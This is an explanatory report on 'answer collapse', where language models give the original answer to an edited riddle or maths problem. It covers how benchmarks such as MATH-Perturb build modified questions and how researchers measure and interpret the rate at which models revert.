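# Answer collapse in language models: giving the original answer to a changed question

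## What answer collapse is

Answer collapse is a mistake made by language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It happens when someone edits a well-known riddle or exam problem so that its correct answer changes, and the model gives the answer to the original version.

The surgeon riddle is one example. In its original form, a car accident injures a boy who is travelling with his father, and the surgeon at the hospital exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle has circulated since the 1970s, and it works because many people assume that a surgeon is a man. Shelly Soffer and three colleagues changed it to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, so the correct answer is the father. Some models still replied that the surgeon must be the mother, according to an account of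 the July 2025 study from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where part of the team works. The team ran each of its questions ten times on seven models, according to a passage of the paper reprinted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

In this report, the *original question* is a well-known question that was probably in the model's training data. The *modified question* is a version of it with a different correct answer. The *original answer* is correct for the original question but wrong for the modified one. A model that gives the original answer to the modified question has *reverted*.

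### Three conditions

An error counts as answer collapse when an edit to the question changes the correct answer, but the model still gives the original answer because it did not take the edit into account.

Whoever writes the modified question has to establish that the answer has changed, which can be hard. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered puzzles, includes a trolley problem in which the five people on the track are already dead and a lever would divert the trolley towards one living person. Pulling the lever now kills someone and saves nobody. But the original problem, with five living people, has no agreed answer. A model that chooses not to pull the lever may have accounted for the five being dead, or it may be repeating one side of the philosophical debate about the original. The surgeon riddle is a clearer test because its original answer is fixed.

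A model can repeat the original answer to a changed question without making an error, because that answer may still be correct. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday; the solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. His horse could still be called Sunday, though, and the researchers accepted that answer as correct.

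Checking what the model answered is easier because it only requires a comparison with the original answer. For example, a model might respond to the modified surgeon riddle by explaining that the boy must have two fathers. This reply is needlessly elaborate and suggests that the old riddle is still influencing the model, but it isn't answer collapse because it differs from the original answer.

Nobody can directly observe why a model gave the original answer. An arithmetic mistake can produce it by accident, for example. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered the sample translations in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from such samples. It found replies that could not have followed from the altered text, but the models might have memorised the published answers, filled in a pattern from languages that are common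 in training data, or done some of both. A claim of answer collapse is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how many rival explanations the researcher has ruled out.

A change can appear in a model's working and still be "not taken into account". *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle with an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic exercise of moving a stack of disks between pegs. The model dismissed the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. This is answer collapse because the statement had no effect on the answer. A reply that pointed out the apparent typo and answered both versions would not count as answer collapse.

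### What a model takes from its training text

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns riddles and facts through these adjustments. If the surgeon riddle and its solution appear on thousands of web pages, the adjustments add up, and "mother" becomes a very probable continuation of text resembling the riddle. Later stages of training teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions, but much of what it absorbed earlier remains.

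A modified question shares nearly all its wording with the original, so most of the text favours the original answer and only the few edited words favour the new one. Researchers have measured a similar contest using prompts that contradict simple facts a model learned in training, such as a prompt that gives London as Poland's capital. Across 31 models, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that larger models tend to favour the memorised answer over the one in the prompt, and that models also tend to do this when the subject occurs more often in text. The pattern varied considerably between model families, and later training did not shift the balance in a consistent direction. These tests used simple facts rather than riddles, but they make it plausible that a question's fame adds to the risk of answer collapse, and they give no reason to expect that size alone will protect a model.

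*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It makes a high score hard to interpret, because the model may have been trained on the solution. *Verbatim recall*, in which a model reproduces a training text word for word or nearly so, is stronger evidence of contamination than a high score. Fascendini and colleagues tested for it by giving nine models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 did so for 3%.

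The same study found that the more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the edited version. This is a correlation, and widely circulated riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. A model that has memorised the original can evidently still answer the edited version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles by this test, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 35% of the edited versions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86%.

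All nine models answered without *extended reasoning*, a long chain of thought that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps. It can use the extra steps to return to the question and correct its first guess, but it can also make a wrong assumption early and base many later steps on it.

### Names in use

Researchers have not settled on a name for the behaviour. Four are common enough to be worth knowing:

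- *Mode collapse* is the term of Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, for a model that misses the difference between the two questions and falls back on its response to the original.
- *Recitation* is what Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, call the repetition of a stock solution after a condition has changed.
- *Phantom recall* comes from Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, and means the confident reproduction of a memorised solution or rationale that no longer fits.
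- *Reasoning rigidity* is the phrase that Jang and colleagues use when a model overrides conditions it has understood and follows a familiar line of reasoning.

These terms are not exact synonyms. "Recitation" and "phantom recall" imply that memory is the cause. "Reasoning rigidity" covers any habitual line of reasoning, including one that ends in a new wrong answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses the same phrase for something unrelated, written reasoning steps that make no difference to the answer.

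### Failures that look similar

Models often score lower on modified questions than on the originals, but some or all of the drop may occur because the edit made the questions harder, not because of answer collapse. If a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and 70 of the modified ones, its 30 wrong answers have to be compared with the original answers to find out how many match. In *MATH-Perturb*, which tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on altered competition problems, original answers made up less than a tenth of the errors for most models.

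A model can also reuse the original problem's method without giving the original answer. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) altered short problems from a psychological test so that they looked much the same but required different mathematics. In one analysis, 95.9% of the errors came from applying the original method, which is strong evidence that the models of that time had not detected the edit. But applying the original method to new numbers usually produces a different wrong answer, so a check for the original answer would miss these errors.

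Sensitivity to wording is closer to the reverse of answer collapse. A model that is sensitive to wording may get a question wrong after it is reworded, even though the correct answer is the same. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised the stories in classic probability paradoxes but kept their structure, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The models often failed to apply the reasoning from the famous version to an unfamiliar one. The same test set includes an altered Monty Hall problem, which tests for answer collapse. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, the contestant does better by staying, so a model that recommends switching has given the original answer.

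Outside *MATH-Perturb*, "mode collapse" usually means a loss of variety, where a system that could produce many different outputs keeps producing the same few. *Pigeonholing* (2026) studies a loss of this kind by sampling 50 responses to a problem, placing one of them in the prompt, sampling 50 more and checking whether they converge on fewer distinct solutions. "Model collapse" usually means that models trained on the output of earlier models deteriorate, losing rare material first. Both terms describe the range of things a model produces, while answer collapse is about whether a particular answer fits the question. A model could word its reply to the modified surgeon riddle in many different ways and still name the mother every time.

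### The Einstellung effect in people

People make a related mistake, known in psychology as the Einstellung effect (from the German for "set" or "attitude"). They tend to keep using a practised method even when it fails or a better one is available. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with problems about imaginary water jars.

Luchins asked participants to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known size. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, pour off 21 units into A, and then pour off 3 units into C twice, or B − A − 2C. Participants solved several problems in a row that this formula solved. Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units. Most of the participants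 who had practised used the long method, while those who had skipped the practice nearly always found the short one.

Another problem comes closer to answer collapse. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The practised formula gives 42, and the solution is 28 − 3. Many practised participants failed to find it, although it is easier than anything they had solved before.

*Misguided Attention*, by cpldcpu, compares this effect to the behavior of language models, which recognize a familiar pattern and apply a learned routine that does not fit. But Luchins had to create the habit by giving participants a run of similar problems just before the test, and people without that practice mostly read the question as it stands. When Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults, the adults solved 80.5% of the edited versions and 50.5% of the originals. The nine models,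 by contrast, solved 50.7% of the edited versions and 84.9% of the originals. If the comparison holds, a language model resembles a participant who has already done the practice problems, because its training text served as the practice.

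## How a question is changed so that its answer must change

To build a modified question, researchers choose a question that models probably saw in training, make the smallest edit that changes the answer, solve the new version from scratch, and check that its wording allows only one reading. For example, *MATH-Perturb*, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, has two edited versions of every question, one that can still be solved by the original method and one that needs a different method.

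### Choosing and editing the question

Huang and colleagues started from MATH, a public collection of problems from American high-school competitions. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, and the team used only level 5 because the best models of the time already solved more than 90% of the whole collection. Models now score close to 100% on the unedited problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 96.4% and GPT-5 third with 96.0% in Vals AI's public ranking, *MATH 500* (2026), in January 2026.

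Developers are free to train on the training portion of MATH but are supposed to keep the test portion out of training. *MATH-Perturb* takes 164 of its 279 problems from the training portion and 115 from the test portion, so comparing the two gives a rough check on whether a model had memorised the originals. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training portion but only 7.3% of their lightly edited versions. On the test portion it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the edited versions. Its score fell only on the training portion, which is the pattern that memorisation would produce. Most of the other models' scores fell far less, though also mainly on the training portion.

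Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited the problems. They wrote two new versions of each:

- A *simple perturbation* changes the answer but leaves the original solution method valid.
- A *hard perturbation* is a small edit after which the original method no longer works.

In both cases, the annotators had to change as little of the text as possible, and the new answer had to differ from the old one.

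In one of the original questions, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that those three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In ten of them the three sit in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. Changing ten people to twelve would be a simple perturbation, because the same reasoning gives 12/220, or 3/55.

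In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting between the first and third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the presenters in order. Ten people could be the second presenter, and their two neighbours could present in either order, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

Another original problem is to find every whole number *n* that satisfies ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean "round down to a whole number". If *n* is even, the left side is 0. If *n* is odd and equals 2*m* + 1, the left side is *m*, so *m* is 2 and *n* is 5. The hard version replaces the 4 with a 9 and the 2 under *n* with a 3, and the task is to find the smallest solution. The solver now has to consider the remainder when *n* is divided by 3, rather than whether *n* is odd or even. The solutions are 10 and 13, so the answer is 10.

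Most simple perturbations change only numbers. Others replace the requested quantity with a related one, add or remove a constraint that makes little difference, or swap a concept for its opposite. Hard perturbations vary more. An annotator might raise the degree of a polynomial to make it harder to factorise, make a number so large that trying every case becomes impractical, or remove a symmetry that the original solution depended on.

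The two kinds are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. A solver who knows that the original round-table answer is 1/12 can multiply it by 1/3, the chance that the person in the middle presents second, and get 1/36. The rounding problem can still be solved by splitting it by remainders, with three cases instead of two. In both examples the old method fails if copied unchanged but works with an extra step. The annotators judged for each problem whether such a change made it a different method.

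### Measuring how close the versions are

Small edits matter because a model that fails on a heavily rewritten question may just be facing a new question. Huang and colleagues used two measures of how close an edited question is to the original. The first was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. The second was the cosine of the angle between the two questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

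The team then tested whether a search based on these embeddings could find the original from the edited version. For each edited problem, the program ranked all 279 originals by similarity. The search scored 1 if the true original came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average was 0.995 for the simple perturbations and 0.986 for the hard ones. Since any rank below first scored at most 1/2, the true original must have come first for at least 271 of the 279 hard versions.

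These scores show that the edited problems remained recognisable, but the program only had to pick each original out of 279 problems on varied subjects, which it could do by topic alone even after a fairly long edit. The round-table question, for instance, grew from 33 words to 53 in its hard version. That gives a model a much clearer sign that the question is different than the rounding problem does, where the edit changes two digits and a few words.

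### Solving the new version

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Each annotator therefore rechecked their own work, and a second annotator independently verified the answer. The team also reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the key and confirmed that the key was right. They discarded edits that failed the quality checks.

Having two people work on each problem also helps catch ambiguity, because people who understand a question differently will often get different answers. The check can still miss some ambiguities, because two mathematicians who know the edit is deliberate will take it seriously, while a reader who doesn't know this might not.

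Expert checking is slow, so some researchers use a model instead. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changed the numbers in mathematical questions and gave both versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its answers to the two versions typically matched less than 10% of the time. When the edit only rephrased the question, they often matched more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that most of the numerical edits changed the correct answer. The remaining matches could come from edits that left the correct answer unchanged, or from Gemini making the mistake being tested and giving the original answer to the changed question.

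### Accuracy on the three versions

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, with the commercial versions dating from February to December 2024. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. On the full set of 279 problems, o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, solved 94.27% of the originals, 94.98% of the simple perturbations and 78.49% of the hard ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 67.03% of the originals, 62.01% of the simple perturbations and 39.43% of the hard ones. All 18 models did worse on the hard perturbations than on the originals.

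*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on the 115 problems from the test portion. The table compares four of its models with three of the 2024 models on those problems.

| Model | Date of version | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 64.4% | 63.5% | 41.7% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 67.0% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
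| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 2025 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2025 | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% |

The 2025 models are small and openly available, and they do about as well on the original problems as o1-mini did. They still score 12 to 21 percentage points lower on the hard versions. Each problem counts for almost a percentage point in a set this size, so differences of three or four points between models may be chance. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how those systems would do.

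### Why a lower score is not enough

Added difficulty probably accounts for at least some of the gap. Annotators were instructed to write versions that required deeper understanding and more advanced skills, so even a model that took every edit into account would likely still score lower.

*RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder. Accuracy fell for the vast majority of models, including GPT-5, and the average loss across all models was 21.7% of the original score. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) predicted how often a small mathematical model would solve the *MATH-Perturb* problems. In most pairs, the predicted success rate was higher for the simple version than for the hard version.

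Comparing a model's results problem by problem narrows down the possible cases of answer collapse a little. In 56 of the 279 cases, o1-mini solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one, though the harder mathematics could equally explain any of these failures. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20 hard versions after failing both of the easier ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people and models find difficult. An edit that an annotator considers harmless may be a serious obstacle for a model, or the other way round.

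Song and colleagues asked whether models keep the same approach when a question changes. They divided each written solution into steps and had another model, Grok-4.1-Fast, sort the steps into eleven categories, such as working backwards, splitting into cases and trying examples. They compared the mix of categories between versions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For Qwen3-8B, the average difference from the original was 0.043 for simple perturbations and 0.066 for hard ones. All six models in the study changed their approach more on the hard perturbations, although they got more of them wrong.

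This is evidence against the idea that models generally answer the hard version by repeating the original solution. Answer collapse could still occur on individual problems, because a few collapsed responses would barely affect the averages, which also include problems that the models solved correctly. The categories are also so broad that two solutions can both split the problem into cases but use entirely different mathematics. A harder problem may also change the mix of steps just because it takes more work.

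Simple perturbations, such as changing a number, usually don't make a question much harder. If a model solves the original and then gives the same answer to the changed version, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. This kind of test can detect a model that has memorised an answer. It tends to miss one that has memorised a method and uses it without checking whether it fits, because the model can pass by applying that method to the new numbers.

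A better way to remove difficulty as a confound is to make the new question trivial. Suppose the first word of the round-table problem changes from "Ten" to "Three". All three people at the table then give presentations, and they are certain to be sitting together, so the answer is 1. The original method fails here because counting by the middle person counts the same group three times and gives a probability of 3, but the answer is obvious without it. If a model that can solve the original replies 1/12, difficulty is not a plausible explanation. The altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues gave to people and models work on the same principle.

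### When the edit looks like a mistake

Trivial questions create a different problem. A question about picking three people out of three is odd, so a reader might reasonably think the writer had mistyped a number. Someone who recognised the original might even know which number was intended. They would correct the question in their head and answer 1/12, and a researcher would record this as answer collapse.

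The objection is serious because an attempt to be helpful produces the answer that the test counts as a failure. People write to chatbots carelessly, and a model that took every typing error literally would be tiresome to use. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier tests, arguing that rewritten questions can become ambiguous. It avoids this by applying fixed rules that change only how a problem's text is presented. That solution is of little use here, since a test for answer collapse has to change what the question means.

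There are good replies to the objection, though they do not answer it completely. A reader who suspects a mistake can mention it and answer both versions. Silently answering a different question is harder to defend, because the person asking has no way of knowing. People also seem to take most odd questions at face value. The adults in Fascendini and colleagues' study solved most of the edited riddles, which would be surprising if people naturally restored the original. The objection is also much weaker against *MATH-Perturb*, where most edited problems look like ordinary competition problems and a 9 in place of a 4 does not look like a typo.

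The history of GSM-Symbolic, a test that Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024, shows how much ambiguous wording can distort a result. The test uses school-level word problems with the names and numbers changed. In one part, called NoOp, the researchers added a statement that contained a number but was supposed to leave the answer unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and many people took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

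A re-run in March 2026 tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements to add, which produced 945 usable questions. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the questions and judged the added statement irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those 117, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

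One of the discarded questions, about a basketball player's score, included a statement that three of his baskets had later been confirmed as worth two points instead of three. This was marked as irrelevant in the answer key, but a sensible reader would adjust the total. A statement that passed the review mentioned unpaid leave that a worker had taken in an earlier month, which clearly did not affect the total in the question. The 2024 version of GPT-4o also stopped failing once the unclear questions were removed, so progress in the models cannot be the main reason the failures stopped.

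The new statements in the re-run may be easier to dismiss than Apple's were. A second review by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 had kept 12%, so their judgments of ambiguity often differed, but the losses were negligible with either set. A model asked to remove confusing questions may remove those that confuse models, including some that people would find clear. A review by people would better settle which questions are ambiguous.

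In a test for answer collapse, the model should act on the edit. NoOp is not such a test, because the model should ignore the added statement and the correct answer stays the same. A model that treats every detail as relevant will do well on a modified riddle but badly on a careless NoOp question, and a model that ignores odd details will do the reverse. The wording has to make clear which response is right, and this is hard for the question's writer to judge, because they already know which one is intended.

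It makes sense to show modified questions to several people who have not seen the answer key and ask them what each question means. Where an edit might be mistaken for a typo, an extra phrase can confirm that it is deliberate. For example, "All three people at the table give a presentation" is much harder to misread than "Three of them". This does not always work on a model. Jang and colleagues found that one dismissed an explicit statement about the puzzle as a typo, but unclear wording does not explain that kind of failure. Researchers can also keep the questions whose meaning readers dispute and report them separately. If models give the original answer just as often when every reader agrees on the meaning, ambiguity is not the cause.

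## Measuring whether the answer reverts

The simplest test for answer collapse is to check whether a model's final answer to the modified question matches the original answer. Such a match is called *answer agreement*. A program can check thousands of responses, too many to read by hand, but some matches will be coincidental.

### From a response to a match

The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the final answer from the response. Researchers often tell the model to put it in a box so that a program can find it.
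2. Normalise it, which means removing differences in spacing, symbols and layout that do not affect its meaning.
3. Test whether it is mathematically equivalent to the original answer.
4. Count the matches.

Huang and colleagues count the responses to modified questions that give the original answer, and call this number *n*_same. To find matches, they normalise the text and then test for equivalence with SymPy, a software package for algebra. The original answer to the round-table problem is 1/12, for example, so a response to the hard version that ends with 10/120 counts as a match. Every match is an error, because every edit changed the correct answer. *xVerify* (2025), which describes a similar procedure for marking answers, defines the equivalence test as a function that returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so *n*_same is the sum of this function over all the modified questions.

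Automatic checkers make mistakes at the third step. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a checker that failed to recognise two ways of typesetting 1/4 as the same number. That checker and another also rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)". According to *TinyV* (2025), a checker may mark an answer wrong because the model wrote "∞" instead of "+∞". Such faults make a model look worse than it is in an ordinary exam, but better than it is in a count of original answers, because some collapsed responses go uncounted.

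A model can also give an answer that the scoring program cannot read. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication, and showed models worked examples from which to infer the new rule. They counted how often the models still gave the ordinary answer. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, the share of unreadable answers fell from 61.5% with no examples to 20.1% with 32. The model also gave the ordinary answer most often with 32 examples. The researchers attributed its erratic results to formatting.

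About 20% of the *MatheMagic* questions had the same answer under the new rule as under the ordinary one. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. With no examples to reveal the new rule, most models scored just under 20%. On the other questions, no model scored above 0.4%, so nearly all of the correct answers had come from the unchanged questions. A count of reversions should exclude those questions.

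### How often the answers matched

The table gives the counts that Huang and colleagues published for 279 simple and 279 hard perturbations. The commercial models all date from 2024.

| Model | Simple: matches / errors | Share | Hard: matches / errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 / 25 | 8.0% | 10 / 61 | 16.4% |
| o1-mini | 0 / 14 | 0% | 9 / 60 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 / 48 | 8.3% | 13 / 92 | 14.1% |
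| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 / 125 | 4.0% | 17 / 183 | 9.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 / 63 | 7.9% | 11 / 121 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4 / 106 | 3.8% | 14 / 169 | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 / 116 | 5.2% | 13 / 171 | 7.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 / 162 | 1.9% | 15 / 205 | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 / 191 | 6.8% | 18 / 251 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 1 / 34 | 2.9% | 5 / 77 | 6.5% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 12 / 167 | 7.2% | 14 / 231 | 6.1% |
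| Mathstral-7B | 11 / 178 | 6.2% | 13 / 238 | 5.5% |
| MetaMath-13B | 13 / 258 | 5.0% | 14 / 263 | 5.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 / 199 | 4.0% | 12 / 239 | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 / 135 | 4.4% | 10 / 203 | 4.9% |
| Deepseek-math-7B | 9 / 186 | 4.8% | 11 / 241 | 4.6% |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 5 / 229 | 2.2% | 9 / 258 | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 / 202 | 1.5% | 7 / 246 | 2.8% |

Original answers made up less than 10% of the errors on the hard perturbations for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the simple perturbations, no model exceeded 8.3%.

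The three exceptions gave the original answer about as often as the average model, with 10, 9 and 13 matches on the hard set compared with a mean of about 12 across all 18 models. Their percentages are high because they made few errors of any kind. That fits what Huang and colleagues say about their strongest models, which had largely stopped making general mistakes such as arithmetic slips, so the remaining problems with memorised material stood out more.

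The counts are also small. For o1-mini, 9 matches among 60 errors give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 26%. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B is about 5% to 11%, so the two overlap. Each count comes from only one response per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the hard round-table problem correctly in half of 20 runs, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating the question as the original. A single run would therefore record a match about 15% of the time.

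### Choosing the denominator

A count of matches becomes a rate when divided by something, and there are at least three reasonable choices:

- *Matches over all questions* is how often someone who asks modified questions will get the original answer.
- *Matches over errors* is the share of a model's mistakes that could be answer collapse.
- *Matches over questions whose original the model solves* leaves out questions where the model may not know the original answer. For consistency, only matches on those same questions should count.

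The choice of denominator can change which model looks worse. Suppose o1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B had each given the original answer to six of the 279 hard questions, or 2.2%. Because o1-mini made 60 errors and Llama-3.1-8B made 251, those six answers would be 10% of o1-mini's errors but 2.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two choices. It reverses problems so that the original answer becomes a given fact and one of the original numbers becomes the unknown. For example, if the original problem asks how many eggs are in 4 rows of 6, the reversed problem says that 24 eggs are in rows of 6 and asks for the number of rows. The team tested 20 open models, ten times per problem. For problems that a model had solved in the original form but failed in the reversed form, they calculated the share of failures that gave the original answer. This share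 ranged from 0.7% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 3.7% on grade-school problems in Swahili.

An older measure leaves out the other wrong answers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited the passages that a model reads before answering. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model should answer "Taiwan", because its task is to answer from the passage. If it answers "Germany", it has reverted to the original answer.

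The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage. They measured how often it then gave the original answer (*p*ₒ) or the substitute (*p*ₛ), and calculated a *memorization ratio*:

*M*_R = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

This ratio compares how often a model follows its memory with how often it follows the passage, but ignores responses that follow neither. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and give the original answer ten times. If the first gives the substitute the other 90 times, its ratio is 10%. If the second gives the substitute ten times and something else 80 times, its ratio is 50%, though it reverted no more often.

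This gap mattered because the study's main model often gave other answers. The model, a 2021 system trained on questions people had typed into Google, usually gave the substitute no more than half the time and never gave the original more than 20% of the time, which often left 30% or more for other answers. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that almost half were names or phrases that did not appear in the passage. Another 7.5% were the original answer in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". The ratio did not count these as reversions because it required an exact match.

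The next table applies each calculation to the results of o1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on the hard perturbations. The third row is an upper limit because some matches may be on questions whose original version the model did not solve. The last row uses the formula for *M*_R without restricting it to solved originals.

| Calculation | o1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches / all questions | 9 / 279 = 3.2% | 18 / 279 = 6.5% |
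| Matches / errors | 9 / 60 = 15.0% | 18 / 251 = 7.2% |
| Matches / originals solved | at most 9 / 263 = 3.4% | at most 18 / 102 = 17.6% |
| Matches / (matches + correct answers) | 9 / 228 = 3.9% | 18 / 46 = 39.1% |

o1-mini looks twice as prone to reverting as Llama-3.1-8B when measured by the share of errors that match the original answer, but only a tenth as prone by the formula for the memorization ratio. Each figure is correct, but a headline that gives only one is easy to misread. It is better to publish the numbers of correct answers, original answers and other errors, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) does this in percentages for questions about edited images.

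### Matches that are not answer collapse

Multiple-choice questions produce many accidental matches. A modified question with four options has three wrong ones, and the original answer is usually among them. If a model that does not know the answer picks each wrong option equally often, a third of its errors will match the original answer. Sixty errors would then produce about 20 matches without any answer collapse. For a question with *k* options, the chance that an error matches is 1/(*k* − 1). For a test with varying numbers of options, it is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over the questions.

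Models choose some wrong options much more often than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

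The chances of the three wrong options add up to 1, so they average one third however unequal they are. One third is therefore too low only if the original answer is more tempting than the other wrong options. It probably is, because the modified question shares most of its wording with a question to which that answer is correct. Even a model that had never seen the original question might choose it for that reason.

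Accidental matches are rarer when the model has to write its own answer, but they still happen. Suppose the original question is how many posts a straight 40-metre fence needs, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. The answer is 9, and if the modified fence is 45 metres long, the new answer is 10. A model that divides 45 by 5 and forgets the extra post will answer 9. The program records this as a match with the original answer, even though the model used the new length and made an unrelated mistake.

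The wording of a test problem can also include the original answer. The problems that Zhao and colleagues reversed state it as a known fact, so a model that fails to solve the problem can copy it. On reversed problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, 2.9% of all answers matched the original answer. Among failures on problems whose original version the model had solved, only 1.5% did. If most matches came from memory of the original, the rate should be higher in this second group. Copying could plausibly explain many of the matches that don't come from memory.

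The wording can matter a lot. In an early version of the same method, the text kept the original question and added the new one after it, and 5.7% of the answers matched the original answer. The figure was 1.4% when another model had rewritten the text as a single natural question. In the two-question version, some of the models may have answered the first question.

Reading the responses helps but does not settle every case. Zhao and colleagues found inconsistent arithmetic in 10.6% of the matches on MATH-500, and these errors could have produced the original answer by chance. In one response, however, the model correctly arrived at −1, objected that the result could not be negative, and then used false arithmetic to reach 20, the original answer. That error looks more like a sign of reversion than an accident.

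### Failures that produce no match

A model can ignore an edit without giving the original answer. Suppose the fence is now 60 metres long and forms a closed loop. It needs 12 posts, because the first post is also the last. A model that uses the method for a straight fence will answer 13. The original answer was 9, so the program records 13 as an ordinary error, although the model has missed the most important change in the question.

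A low count of matches with the original answer does not show that a model noticed the edits. The model may apply the original method to the new numbers and get a different wrong answer, which is not answer collapse but may have the same cause. This problem is worst for hard perturbations that change both the numbers and the method. Matches are more informative when an edit leaves the original numbers in place, as in the hard round-table problem, because a model that overlooks the edit will then arrive at 1/12 again.

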